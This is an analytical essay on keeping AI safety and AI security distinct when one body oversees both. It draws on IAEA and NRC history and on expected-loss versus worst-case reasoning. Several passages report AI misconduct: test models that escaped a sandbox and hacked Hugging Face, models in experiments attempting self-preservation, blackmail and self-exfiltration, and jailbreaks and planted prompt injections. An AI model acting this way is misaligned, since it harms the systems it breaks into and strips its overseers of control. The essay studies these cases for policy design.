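# Keeping AI Safety and AI Security Distinct When One Body Oversees Both

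## What is the difference between safety and security?

Safety means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, misuse and other deliberate harmful acts. Many industries need both, and a measure that serves one can interfere with the other. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how barriers meant to delay intruders until the police arrive can also keep out the fire brigade or block an evacuation route. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) now involves both safety and security, and several governments and companies have given both tasks to a single body.

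Clashes of this kind do occur. When a pipe burst at the Surry Power Station in the United States, water and steam soaked a security card reader about 50 feet away. Key cards then stopped opening the plant's doors, and one operator was stuck in a stairway for a time. The plant later fitted electric override switches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* describes the event and estimates how much such failures matter. Locked doors would stop an operator from acting in time during an accident only if the card reader failed, the mechanical key was unavailable, and the operator was too slow in breaking through the doors. NRC staff assumed a chance of one in a hundred for each of the first two, and put the third at 12 percent in the worst sequence they examined. Multiplying these gives about one in 80,000. The staff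 gave the problem a low priority, although US rules do require access controls that let authorised people in and out quickly in an emergency.

### The nuclear definitions

The IAEA's 2022 *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation risks". It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve or target radioactive material or related facilities and activities. The glossary also lists an older definition that refers to "malicious acts" instead. The change of wording could matter in borderline cases. For example, an employee who props open a secure door to save time acts intentionally and without permission, but hardly with malice.

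The two definitions overlap. In a note to both entries, the IAEA says there is "not an exact distinction" between the terms. According to the note, security concerns intentional acts by people, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so sabotage that releases radiation falls under both. The IAEA's *What is meant by a cliff edge effect?* explains that the agency issued the glossary as an interim edition because some usage, particularly in security, still needs reconciling.

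Much of the overlap between safety and security comes from their shared purpose of protecting people and the environment. At a nuclear power plant, both do this mainly by preventing a large release of radioactive material. The thick containment structure around a reactor holds radiation in after an accident and also protects the reactor from an assault. The IAEA's panel adds that the acceptable level of risk is presumably the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

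### Two ways to draw the line

People who do separate the terms mostly do so in one of two ways, the first of which is by intent. On this view, a safety event begins with an earthquake, a broken pipe or an operator's mistake, while a security event begins with someone who wants to steal or destroy something and will try to get around any protection in place. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has garbled anything. This is enough to catch accidental errors, but an attacker who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key that the attacker lacks.

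The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of the harm. Safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms where one word now covers both, takes these short definitions from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes both ways of drawing the distinction and treats them as two aspects of the same one.

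Classifying a hazard by intent and classifying it by the direction of harm often give the same result, but they differ for an earthquake. Nobody intends an earthquake, so it is a safety matter if classified by intent, and the nuclear industry treats it as one. It would be a security matter if classified by direction, because the surroundings are damaging the plant. Usage also varies between industries. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

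A recent AI case shows the same disagreement. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), the models were working on a test of their hacking skills and no outsider had prompted the attack. Judged by intent, this was a safety failure, since no person meant any harm. Judged by direction, the answer depends on whose system is considered. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed its surroundings, but a clear security failure for Hugging Face, which suffered an intrusion from outside. OpenAI's chief executive called it a "security incident". Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked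 real systems during testing, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

### Four AI cases

The table applies both lines to four kinds of event that an AI overseer might have to deal with.

| Event | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a user's files by mistake | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security |
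| A user seeks a model's help with a weapon | Security | Safety |
| A model pursues a goal that nobody gave it | Safety, if only people can have intent | Safety, unless the model attacks the system that contains it |

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by running commands on a computer. If it misreads an instruction, it can delete files before anyone steps in. This is a safety failure, and it is easy to classify when the cause is known. But if the agent deleted the files because an attacker had planted an instruction in a web page that it read, a security failure led to the safety failure. An investigator might not know whether the cause was a mistake or an attack until someone had gone through the logs.

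The theft of a model's weights is nearly as easy to classify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The theft is a security matter by either way of drawing the line, but Qi and colleagues would count any harm the thief then does to others with the model under safety.

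The user who wants help with a weapon is harder to classify. This is misuse, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The user's intent suggests a security problem, but nobody has damaged the model or stolen anything, and the danger comes from the system, as it does in an accident. The classification also depends on whether the user simply asked, which attacks nothing, or used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and so broke a protective part of the system. Qi and colleagues discuss the common example of a jailbroken model that explains how to build a bomb. Critics reply that such answers are naive and impractical, so the practical hazard is small. Security specialists still consider the broken safeguard a failure, because the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. The hazard is also no longer only theoretical. The *International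 AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The hardest case to classify is a model with a goal of its own. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking, and in this case it has failed. A human adversary need not be involved, and the IAEA's note refers to intentional actions "by people", so the nuclear definitions, read literally, make this a safety problem. Yet the behaviour can look like an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, blackmail and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) among the behaviours seen in controlled experiments. Those experiments set up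 specific circumstances and do not establish how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. Still, a model that copies out its own weights leaves its developer in much the same position as a theft would. Whether the nuclear comparison has a proper place for such a model needs separate treatment.

The outcome people most fear from such a model is loss of control, where they can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that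 escapes a test environment for a day before engineers shut it down could meet the European definition but would not meet the report's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers often leave "control" undefined, and argues that people could lose control without any AI gaining it if AI caused enough disruption.

### What "AI safety" covers

Experts agree more about what AI security means than about what AI safety means. Those who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025 all took security to mean protecting models from threats such as hacking, data breaches and tampering with training data. They were divided on safety. Some took it to mean that a system works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, and others included deepfakes and biased decisions.

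The biggest disagreement is over misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so misuse falls under safety. It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of source code. Lin and colleagues object to defining safety this broadly, as an earlier edition of the Report also did. They confine safety to unintended harm and put deliberate misuse under security, because different threats call for different tools. They concede that it can be hard to tell whether a particular misuse is a safety failure or a security failure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), like the Report, uses safety as the umbrella term for both kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues found other writers who treat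 safety as a part of security.

Lin and colleagues appeal to the established engineering meanings of safety and security. The IAEA's note only partly supports them. It reserves security for intentional acts, but its account of safety covers harm "whatever the cause", which is closer to the broad usage they criticise. The narrower sense of safety is still more useful for a comparison with the nuclear industry, because safety could not lose priority to security if it included security. In this narrower sense, misuse is a security problem and alignment is a safety problem.

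Alignment is only part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what they intended. An agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still cause an accident if whoever wrote them overlooked a hazard.

These disputes have practical effects. A US National Science Foundation research programme on the safety of learning systems expressly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA funded such work under a separate programme. Qi and colleagues worry that if nobody spells out the scope of "AI safety", academics might call for safety rules and assume they include security. Officials used to the narrow meaning might then write rules that leave security out.

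### Two worries about joint bodies

An organization can also neglect safety, which became a concern when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Axios reported at the time that it was unclear which safety work might lose priority as the United States changed its approach. A researcher told Axios that some safety work in Britain, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. A regulator, institute or company office that oversees both safety and security (a joint body) might neglect one of them in two ways.

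The first is crowding out, where one task loses money, staff or attention because another task in the same body takes them. For AI, alignment research looks more exposed than security, since hackers and fraudsters are already at work and the worst alignment failures are still forecasts. The best evidence would be figures for staff, spending and published work on each task before and after the two were combined. A fall in alignment work would be stronger evidence of crowding out if security work grew at the same time, and if similar bodies without a security task saw no such fall. It would be weaker evidence if the government had cut the whole budget or had lost interest in alignment anyway. A fall in alignment's share of the total is also weak evidence, because a security task can bring in new money, and alignment might then have more staff than before but a smaller share. A change of name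 proves very little either way. If alignment work held steady or grew after a merger, that would be evidence against crowding out.

Conflicting incentives are a separate problem that could arise even in a well-funded body. They exist where doing well at one task gives a body a reason to do the other badly. If its staff find a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, disclosing it could help other developers avoid the same accident, but it could also help attackers exploit the flaw. Cases in which a joint body held back a warning or softened a finding to protect its other task would support this worry, but only if a separate safety body would probably have acted differently. Safety and security can clash however many regulators a country has, as when locked doors slow down firefighters, so a clash by itself is no argument against joint bodies.

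A joint body that looked for such clashes in its own rules and fixed them would be evidence against the worry, and the NRC is one example. In 1982 it had a committee examine whether its security requirements were making reactors less safe. The committee found no clear problem but saw that there could be one, and the NRC later changed its rules to allow quick access, and even the suspension of security measures, in an emergency. This is the NRC's own account, and it concerns physical access, where the safety and security sides could both see the problem and agree on a fix.

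## Does nuclear guidance call for two cultures and two regulators?

Nuclear guidance does not call for two regulators. The IAEA leaves that choice to each country, and its safety advisers pointed to the advantages of a single regulator as early as 2010. The guidance is less settled on culture, the shared attitudes and habits that give safety or security the attention it needs in an organisation. A 2005 treaty amendment requires organisations that protect nuclear material to give due priority to a security culture. In 2023 IAEA advisers recommended one integrated culture instead of two, but experts writing in a 2024 IAEA report said the two cultures cannot merge.

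### How the two tracks formed

The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (April 2023), by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) and the Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec), recounts the history of both tracks. Security work began with the fear that someone would steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium and make a bomb. In March 1972 the IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection, which covers measures such as guards, barriers and alarms. An updated version in 1975 dealt only with the theft and recovery of nuclear material. The fifth revision, in 2011, also covered sabotage. Governments regarded security as their own business and kept the details secret, so there was little international cooperation.

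Governments treated reactor safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across borders. Within a year, states agreed on two safety conventions, one on giving early warning of accidents and the other on helping each other after them. They adopted two more in the 1990s, on nuclear power plants and radioactive waste. INSAG introduced the idea of safety culture in its 1986 report on Chernobyl.

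The common description of security as the younger discipline is only partly right. The first physical protection recommendations came 14 years before Chernobyl, and the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect in 1987, nine years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The early security rules were narrow, though. The 1987 convention set out duties for material in international transport, but for material inside a country it established only that protection was necessary, not how to provide it. Radioactive sources in hospitals and factories had no international security rules. The prevailing view was that the strongest sources were "self-protected" and that ordinary safety practice was enough for them.

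By the late 1990s a rise in nuclear trafficking had shown that the convention needed strengthening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA's member states agreed to speed up work on security. In 2005 states adopted an amendment to the convention and a separate treaty on nuclear terrorism. The IAEA launched its Nuclear Security Series in 2006 and added a guide to security culture in 2008. The amendment took until 2016 to come into force. It had 119 parties in September 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019). Two years later it had 123, while the original convention had 160.

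The IAEA defines safety culture and security culture differently, which could matter to an organisation trying to combine them. A safety culture gives safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The IAEA defines security culture as a means to support and enhance security, and the 2005 amendment asks for "due priority". Taken literally, this wording puts safety first wherever the two conflict, although the advisers consider them equally important.

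### Two sets of documents

The IAEA publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series. Each has a short statement of fundamentals at the top, a middle tier called "requirements" for safety and "recommendations" for security, and detailed guides at the bottom. Countries are free to ignore either series, although the IAEA expects them to base national rules on both.

The two series also go through different committees. Five committees work on safety standards, covering nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, under a Commission on Safety Standards, while a single committee works on security guidance. The Board of Governors, which represents member states, approves every safety requirement, but the only security guidance it approves is the top document, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals. The rest needs only the approval of the head of the IAEA's Department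 of Nuclear Safety and Security.

The IAEA has five safety committees and one security committee, but this is a rough measure of importance because only the safety committees divide their subject by topic. Most security guidance lacks the Board's formal backing, which is better evidence that security has had lower standing. The IAEA's advisers also found that the people involved put more effort into the safety standards than into the security guidance. They acknowledged that this might reflect different challenges, but suggested that both processes could need reform.

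The IAEA has separate specialists and separate document series for safety and security, but one department produces both series. An internal committee checks drafts for points where safety and security affect each other.

In April 2009 a joint task force of AdSec and the Commission on Safety Standards began considering whether to integrate the IAEA's safety and security series. It concluded that safety and security were equally important and that the review process should reflect this. In the long term, it wanted a merged series under a new Commission on Safety and Security Standards. The IAEA set up a security guidance committee and a procedure for coordinating drafts, but by 2023 it had not merged the series.

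The 2023 advisers still favoured a common drafting process, which they thought would probably be more effective and use fewer resources. They were more cautious about the fundamentals, because the safety document is a set of principles while the security document is a more prescriptive list of what a country's security system must contain. They did not think the security list could be rewritten as principles, and wrote that countries would still need it even if there were common principles. They also asked for a single glossary, and the IAEA had by then issued the interim one that defines both terms.

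### The 2010 report: two cultures under one management

INSAG first examined the relationship between safety and security closely in its 2010 report, INSAG-24. Members of AdSec helped, but INSAG alone took responsibility for the text, so the report mainly reflects the safety side's view. It covers only nuclear power plants and security measures under the operator's control. In the foreword, INSAG's chairman described the security regime as "far less developed" than the safety regime.

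The IAEA's safety advisers identified three differences that need attention when an organisation integrates safety and security. The first is the role of the state. An operator can run a plant safely with its own staff, but it cannot hold off every possible attacker. The government has intelligence about threats that the operator lacks, and it may have to send armed forces to retake a plant. Second, safety and security staff tend to have different backgrounds. Many security staff come from the military or the police, while other plant staff resemble the general population, but with more engineers and mechanics. Third, they handle information differently, because safety usually benefits from openness and security often depends on secrecy.

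INSAG did not recommend separate organisations for safety and security. It noted that many countries see advantages in one regulator, because the two fields are closely related and a single agency can more easily keep its rules compatible. It did not tell countries with two regulators to merge them, but it considered it essential that the two have a mechanism for consulting each other. It also warned that a single regulator would still depend on other bodies for some security work, such as intelligence and armed response.

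INSAG was firmer about operators. It wanted a "single, unified management structure" at each site to hold ultimate responsibility for both safety and security, and a single chain of command in an emergency. Otherwise a security manager and a safety manager could give contradictory orders as an accident developed.

Yet INSAG wrote of safety and security cultures in the plural. It recommended that regulators promote both, "taking into account their similarities and differences", and that managers teach each group of staff why the other's work matters. So in 2010 the safety advisers considered a joint organisation compatible with two distinct cultures.

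### The 2023 report: time for one culture?

Separate cultures for safety and security were already falling out of favour by 2018, when an IAEA technical meeting discussed how the two affect each other. World Nuclear News reported that participants wanted to raise awareness of the issue, particularly in countries "where separate cultures still exist". AdSec's chair, Laercio Vinhas, was less prescriptive, saying that national approaches varied with each country's facilities and legal system.

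For the 2023 joint report, the security advisers joined INSAG as full authors. They wrote that separating the cultures had been "necessary and useful" when strengthening security became a priority, but they now thought conditions had changed, mainly because of the new treaties. They also argued that safety and security staff at a plant answer to the same leaders, who shape the behaviour of both groups. Many of the desired habits are the same, such as questioning assumptions and reporting problems.

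The report is less consistent about what should replace the two cultures. In one passage the advisers suggest better coordination between the two, "not excluding a long term goal" of a joint culture. In another they call for a "strongly coordinated culture". The recommendations, read alone, make the advisers seem more certain than they were, because there they ask for "a more advanced, integrated culture" rather than two separate ones.

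They also did not mean that every country should have one regulator. Where separate authorities exist, they recommended dedicated cooperation between them. The IAEA's *New Publication*, which announced the report, describes the aim as an integrated culture among the national institutions "respectively responsible" for safety and security. On that description, a country could keep two regulators and still develop an integrated culture.

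The advisers' opinions are not binding and do not necessarily represent the views of the IAEA or its member states. The advisers also offer little evidence that an integrated culture works better, such as a comparison between plants with one culture and plants with two. Their recommendation deserves some weight as the considered judgement of experienced people from both fields, but it has not been tested.

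### The 2024 report: two cultures that cannot merge

Experts from regulators and other national authorities took the opposite view in the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024). They wrote in one place that safety culture and security culture "need not be merged", and in another that they "cannot be merged into one culture". They wanted organisations to maintain both cultures so that they complement each other, and to establish some common values.

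The experts gave a practical reason for keeping the two cultures apart. Safety managers want employees to report their own mistakes without fear of blame, so that everyone can learn from them. Security managers examine a mistake for signs that the employee might be working for an attacker. Suspicion may discourage employees from reporting mistakes, but without any suspicion an organisation may miss a saboteur. The experts also called these differences superficial, since both fields have to balance understanding against complacency. This weakens their claim that the cultures cannot merge, but it does not show that merging them would be easy.

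The 2023 and 2024 reports are better read as evidence of a disagreement that the IAEA has not settled than as a report and a reply. The experts behind the 2024 report met between November 2018 and May 2020, well before the advisers published the 2023 one. The later report also has no greater authority, because it represents expert opinion and not a consensus of member states.

The documents with more formal standing do not settle the question either, because an organisation could follow all of them with one culture or two. The 2005 amendment requires a security culture but does not rule out combining it with a safety culture. The IAEA's Fundamental Safety Principles require an integrated approach to safety and security measures, so that neither compromises the other. The IAEA's safety requirements also require organisations to integrate the two in their management systems.

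The 2024 experts saw drawbacks in both separate and single organisations. Separate organisations can find it harder to resolve a conflict, but an open conflict may expose a problem that a single organisation would have missed. In a single organisation led by one discipline, the leaders may favour that discipline when they allocate resources and make decisions. This is the clearest warning in the IAEA material that one discipline can crowd out the other, and it applies equally to safety and security.

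For common rules, the experts recommended the principle of "the same wherever possible, different wherever necessary", but warned that harmonised rules can become too general and dilute the expertise each field needs. In their experience, regulators tend to alternate between harmonising and specialising.

### One regulator or two?

The IAEA's advisers named four countries with one regulator for both safety and security, and two with a separate regulator for each. Case studies in the IAEA's 2024 report add two more single regulators and describe how some of them divide the work.

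| Country | Regulators | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | One | Security is one of 14 areas that the regulator assesses |
| Hungary | One | A plant needs a separate licence for physical protection |
| Pakistan | One | Security has its own department, but one licence covers both tasks |
| Sweden | One | New rules treat safety, security and radiation protection together |
| United Kingdom | One | Safety and security have separate but closely matched principles |
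| United States | One | Specific rules or guidance cover the effects of safety and security on each other |
| Australia | Two | One body for safety, another for security and control of nuclear material |
| France | Two | One body for safety, another for security and control of nuclear material |

These examples are not a full count. The 2023 advisers reported that the number of single regulators was growing, and that most countries without nuclear power have only one regulator. Some countries divide the work by material instead, with one body for nuclear material and a second for other radioactive substances, such as medical sources.

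In January 2025, France merged its nuclear safety authority with the institute that had provided much of the authority's technical expertise. A government ministry kept responsibility for protecting nuclear sites against attack, so France still has separate regulators for safety and security.

The single regulators differ considerably in how far they combine safety and security. At nuclear sites, each Hungarian inspector inspects either safety or security. The regulator lets one person cover both only at low-risk facilities and small users of radioactive material, because it considers larger sites too complex. Hungary's national police headquarters also helps decide whether a plant's armed response is adequate, so even this single regulator does not handle security alone.

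Sweden has gone further toward treating safety and security together. In 2008 it merged its nuclear safety inspectorate with its radiation protection institute, and the new authority based its rules on a single term, *strålsäkerhet*. Those rules now cover security too. The authority had found that the boundaries between the fields were unclear, and that a measure in one could help or hinder another.

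The Canadian nuclear regulator's document on safety culture uses "safety culture" to mean both safety and security culture, except where it distinguishes them. It describes the two as coexisting and sharing the aim of limiting risk. This usage has the same drawback as using "AI safety" to include security, because a reader who sees only "safety culture" in a policy cannot tell whether its writers considered security.

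These countries show that a joint regulator can keep specialist staff, separate rules or separate licences. But most of the case studies come from the regulators themselves and describe arrangements more than results, so they do not settle whether the merged regulators neglected either task.

### Did separation protect the younger discipline?

The 2023 report implies that security was weaker than safety, that a period of separation allowed security to grow, and that the two can now be combined. If that is right, an AI body might want to separate alignment from security for a time, even if it expects to combine them later.

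The advisers never explain why separation was necessary. A plausible reason is that safety was so well established in 2005 that a single culture would have been a safety culture, with security as a minor part. A separate security culture gave managers something distinct to promote and assess. The 2024 report's warning about bodies led by one discipline supports this reading.

The history fits another explanation equally well, which is that security grew after 2001 because governments feared terrorism and wanted it to grow. They negotiated treaties and paid for new programmes, and the separate security culture was one result. Nobody can tell from this sequence whether security would have grown more slowly inside a common culture. Secrecy and national control also explain much of the original separation, and there is little sign that anyone designed it to protect a weak discipline from a strong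 one.

It is also doubtful that security had caught up when the advisers called for integration. They based their view mainly on the treaties, which most countries had joined. But security still had one committee to safety's five, and the advisers acknowledged that the IAEA's security programme depended on voluntary contributions. Those can fall when donors lose interest. By these measures, security was still the weaker discipline in 2023, and integration could still have put it at risk.

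Any protection the separate culture gave did not require a separate regulator. The United States had one regulator for both safety and security throughout the period, and in 2010 INSAG described the advantages of that arrangement while still considering security far less developed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which also oversees both, strengthened security. It gave security inspectors incentives to reach qualifications similar to those of safety inspectors, and in 2017 it published security principles modelled on its established safety principles. The regulator reported in its case study for the IAEA report that this raised the profile of security. Although that is its own assessment, the case is a counterexample to the idea that a weaker discipline can grow only in its own organisation.

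The argument from sequence therefore moderately supports separate specialists, guidance and career paths within a joint body, but gives very little support to separate regulators.

### When would the argument apply to alignment?

Security was the weaker discipline in the nuclear industry, but in AI the weaker one would be alignment, a part of safety that is much newer than the established profession of computer security, which has decades of practice. The argument would support protecting alignment only in a body where alignment is the weaker partner. That is likely in an institute whose leaders and largest teams work on cyberattacks or misuse. It is less likely in a company where alignment researchers founded the safety department and security staff joined later, and there the same argument would support protecting security.

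The IAEA case suggests judging which partner is weaker by who approves each team's work and whether its funding is permanent, as well as by staff numbers. An alignment team with 30 researchers on temporary grants could be weaker than a security team of ten with a guaranteed budget.

Separation would also have to give alignment something it would not otherwise get. Nuclear security gained treaties, guidance and a committee of its own. When Hungary added radiation protection and the oversight of buildings to its regulator's tasks, the government authorised 86 additional staff in 2015. An alignment unit with a separate name but no extra posts or protected budget would gain little. It might lose influence, because its staff would no longer attend the meetings where the larger team made decisions.

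Alignment would also need enough settled knowledge to support its own guidance. By the time the Nuclear Security Series began, governments had more than 30 years of experience with physical protection recommendations. Alignment researchers have tests and methods, but they do not yet agree on what evidence would show that a highly capable model is safe. A separate unit could still protect their research, but it would be less able to issue detailed standards. A body that demanded such standards too early might focus on whatever was easiest to measure.

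The benefits would also have to outweigh the drawbacks of keeping the specialists apart. Nuclear security planners need safety experts to tell them which equipment an attacker could damage to cause a release. AI security staff might need alignment researchers to tell them how a model could try to evade its restrictions. If the two groups rarely worked together, each might assume the other was handling a problem.

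Finally, the body would need a way to decide when separation was no longer necessary. The 2023 advisers pointed to the treaties and to the fifteen years that had passed since the amendment. Pakistan's regulator has a more careful plan, which is to assess both safety culture and security culture before working out how to integrate them. It has developed a programme for assessing safety culture and is working on a method for security culture. An AI body could similarly check whether its alignment team had stable funding, experienced staff and a say in major decisions before combining the teams. If the alignment team had none of these after several years apart, the body would have to ask whether separation was helping.

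## Do safety and security need different methods?

Safety and security need partly different methods, mainly because attackers, unlike accidents, react to defences. Safety engineers estimate how often each fault will occur and try to reduce the average loss. Security specialists assume an opponent who will look for the weakest point, and they try to reduce the worst loss that opponent could cause. The two groups can recommend different spending based on the same facts, so a joint body that uses only one approach may unintentionally neglect either safety or security. The fields have still borrowed a good deal from each other, and nuclear safety has long used both kinds of reasoning.

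### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose an organisation has to choose a protective measure, *d*, from several that it could afford. To deal with accidents, its engineers list the events that could happen and estimate the probability *p* of each. They also estimate the loss *L* that each event would cause if the organisation had chosen measure *d*. They multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected loss, or the average over many similar months, and the engineers recommend the measure that makes it smallest:

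> choose *d* to minimise Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*d*, *s*), summed over every event *s*

The usual reasoning about attacks leaves out the probabilities. Analysts list the attacks, *a*, that an opponent could carry out, and find the one that would do the most damage against each measure. They recommend the measure whose worst attack does the least damage. Mathematicians call this rule minimax, because it minimises a maximum:

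> choose *d* to minimise max *L*(*d*, *a*), taken over every attack *a* in the set *A*

The result depends heavily on which attacks the analysts put in the set *A*. If they include every attack they can imagine, no affordable measure will look adequate.

Qi and colleagues find both rules in machine learning. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers collect many examples and adjust the model until it rarely answers them, which reduces the average loss over a fixed collection. An attacker can go outside that collection and keep rewording a request until one version works. Qi and colleagues add that a fault that occurs by accident one time in a million might occur every time when an attacker controls the conditions.

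Backup equipment has the same weakness. If two pumps each fail once in every thousand uses, and the failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a million uses. But an attacker who can reach both pumps can disable both, so the second pump adds much less protection against sabotage than the multiplication suggests. The NRC's estimate for locked doors also came from multiplying separate probabilities, so it would not apply to an intruder who had broken the card reader and stolen the key.

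### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company that runs an AI system loses 100 a month to accidental faults and faces a 5 percent chance each month of an attack that would cost 1,000. The company can afford only one of two fixes. Fix A removes 90 percent of the accidental loss, and fix B removes all of the attack loss. Neither affects the other kind of loss.

| | Accidental loss | Added loss if attacked | Expected loss | Worst loss |
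|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 100 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,100 |
| Fix A | 10 | 1,000 | 60 | 1,010 |
| Fix B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The expected loss is 60 under fix A (10 plus 5 percent of 1,000) and 100 under fix B. A company will therefore choose A if it wants to minimise expected loss, and B if it wants to minimise the worst loss.

If the chance of attack is *p*, fix A leaves an expected loss of 10 + 1,000*p*, while fix B leaves 100 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* is 0.09, so B has the lower expected loss only if the chance of attack exceeds 9 percent.

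In practice, analysts seldom know the chance of an attack that precisely. If they knew only that it was between 2 and 20 percent, the expected loss under A could be anywhere from 30 to 210, and they could not tell whether A was better than B. The chance may also depend on which fix the company buys, because attackers who learned that it had bought A would know it had no defence against them. If this raised the chance of attack from 5 to 20 percent, A would have more than twice the expected loss of B. An analyst can still use averages in this case by estimating the chance of attack separately for each fix, rather than assuming it is the same for both.

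The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how unlikely an attack is. Under this rule, the company would still choose B if the chance of an attack were one in 10,000 a month. It would then lose about 90 extra a month to prevent an attack that might come once in 800 years.

The rules conflict here only because the company can't afford both fixes. If it could, the expected loss and the worst loss would both fall to 10. A shortage of money is also when one task is most likely to crowd out another.

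### How the nuclear industry plans for accidents

The nuclear method closest to the expected-loss rule is probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and what their consequences will be. The IAEA's 2024 guide to the method describes three levels. At Level 1, analysts start with events such as a broken component or a fire, work out which sequences could damage the reactor's fuel, and estimate how often each would occur. At Level 2, they estimate how much radioactive material would then escape and how often. At Level 3, they estimate the effects on public health and the contamination of land and food, which comes closest to a full calculation of expected loss.

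Analysts have carried out Level 1 assessments for most of the world's nuclear power plants. They can estimate many of the frequencies from records of failures at the same plant or similar ones, and the IAEA recommends updating the assessment with new records. Its guide covers accidental aircraft crashes into a plant but excludes hazards from malicious acts.

Nuclear engineers also use a design basis accident, an accident that the plant must be able to withstand. The operator derives it and the regulator reviews it, as the IAEA's advisers explained in 2023. The operator must then show, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the accident would have no unacceptable radiological effect inside or outside the plant. Designers must also consider some accidents that are more severe than this. They can use realistic assumptions for these, but must keep any release within set limits.

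Frequency helps determine which accidents belong in the design basis. According to the IAEA's guide to safety analysis, some countries include accidents expected between once in 100 years and once in a million years. They treat more frequent events as disturbances to expect during a plant's life. Some accidents rarer than once in a million years still need attention because they represent a type of risk the reactor must be protected from.

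Nuclear safety engineers use frequencies to help select the accidents they analyse, but they then assume unfavourable conditions and check that the plant survives. This is closer to worst-case reasoning than to minimising expected loss. The IAEA's safety advisers wrote in 2010 that identifying accident risks relies on expert judgement and operating experience, often with probabilistic methods as a complement.

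### How governments define the attacker

The security counterpart is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. The government defines it and can specify the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, and any help from inside the plant. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, it covers the capabilities of both insiders and outsiders.

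| | Design basis accident | Design basis threat |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An accident | An attacker |
| Who sets it | The operator, with review by the regulator | The government |
| Main grounds for including a case | Frequency and type of risk | Capability, motive and policy |
| Who deals with anything worse | The operator, then public emergency services | Mainly the state, with the operator's help |

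In its 2021 guidance, the IAEA recommends building this description from a national threat assessment. Officials start by removing adversaries who lack the ability or the motive to cause serious harm, but they should be cautious about removing a capable group just because it seems to lack a motive. They also should not remove an adversary because a plant's existing guards could stop it, since the operator might later decide those guards are unnecessary and dismiss them.

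Next, officials sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and give each type a realistic set of abilities. The IAEA advises against simply combining the most extreme features of different groups. Officials then adjust the description for policy reasons. They tend to assume a more capable attacker out of caution when intelligence is poor, but may assume a less capable one after comparing costs and benefits. Finally, they adapt the description to the particular site and consult other authorities before adopting it.

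The result is a credible attacker rather than the worst one imaginable. In the minimax formula, the government chooses the set of attacks *A*, and the operator looks for a measure *d* that withstands all of them. The government considers likelihood and cost when it chooses *A*, before the operator does any worst-case reasoning.

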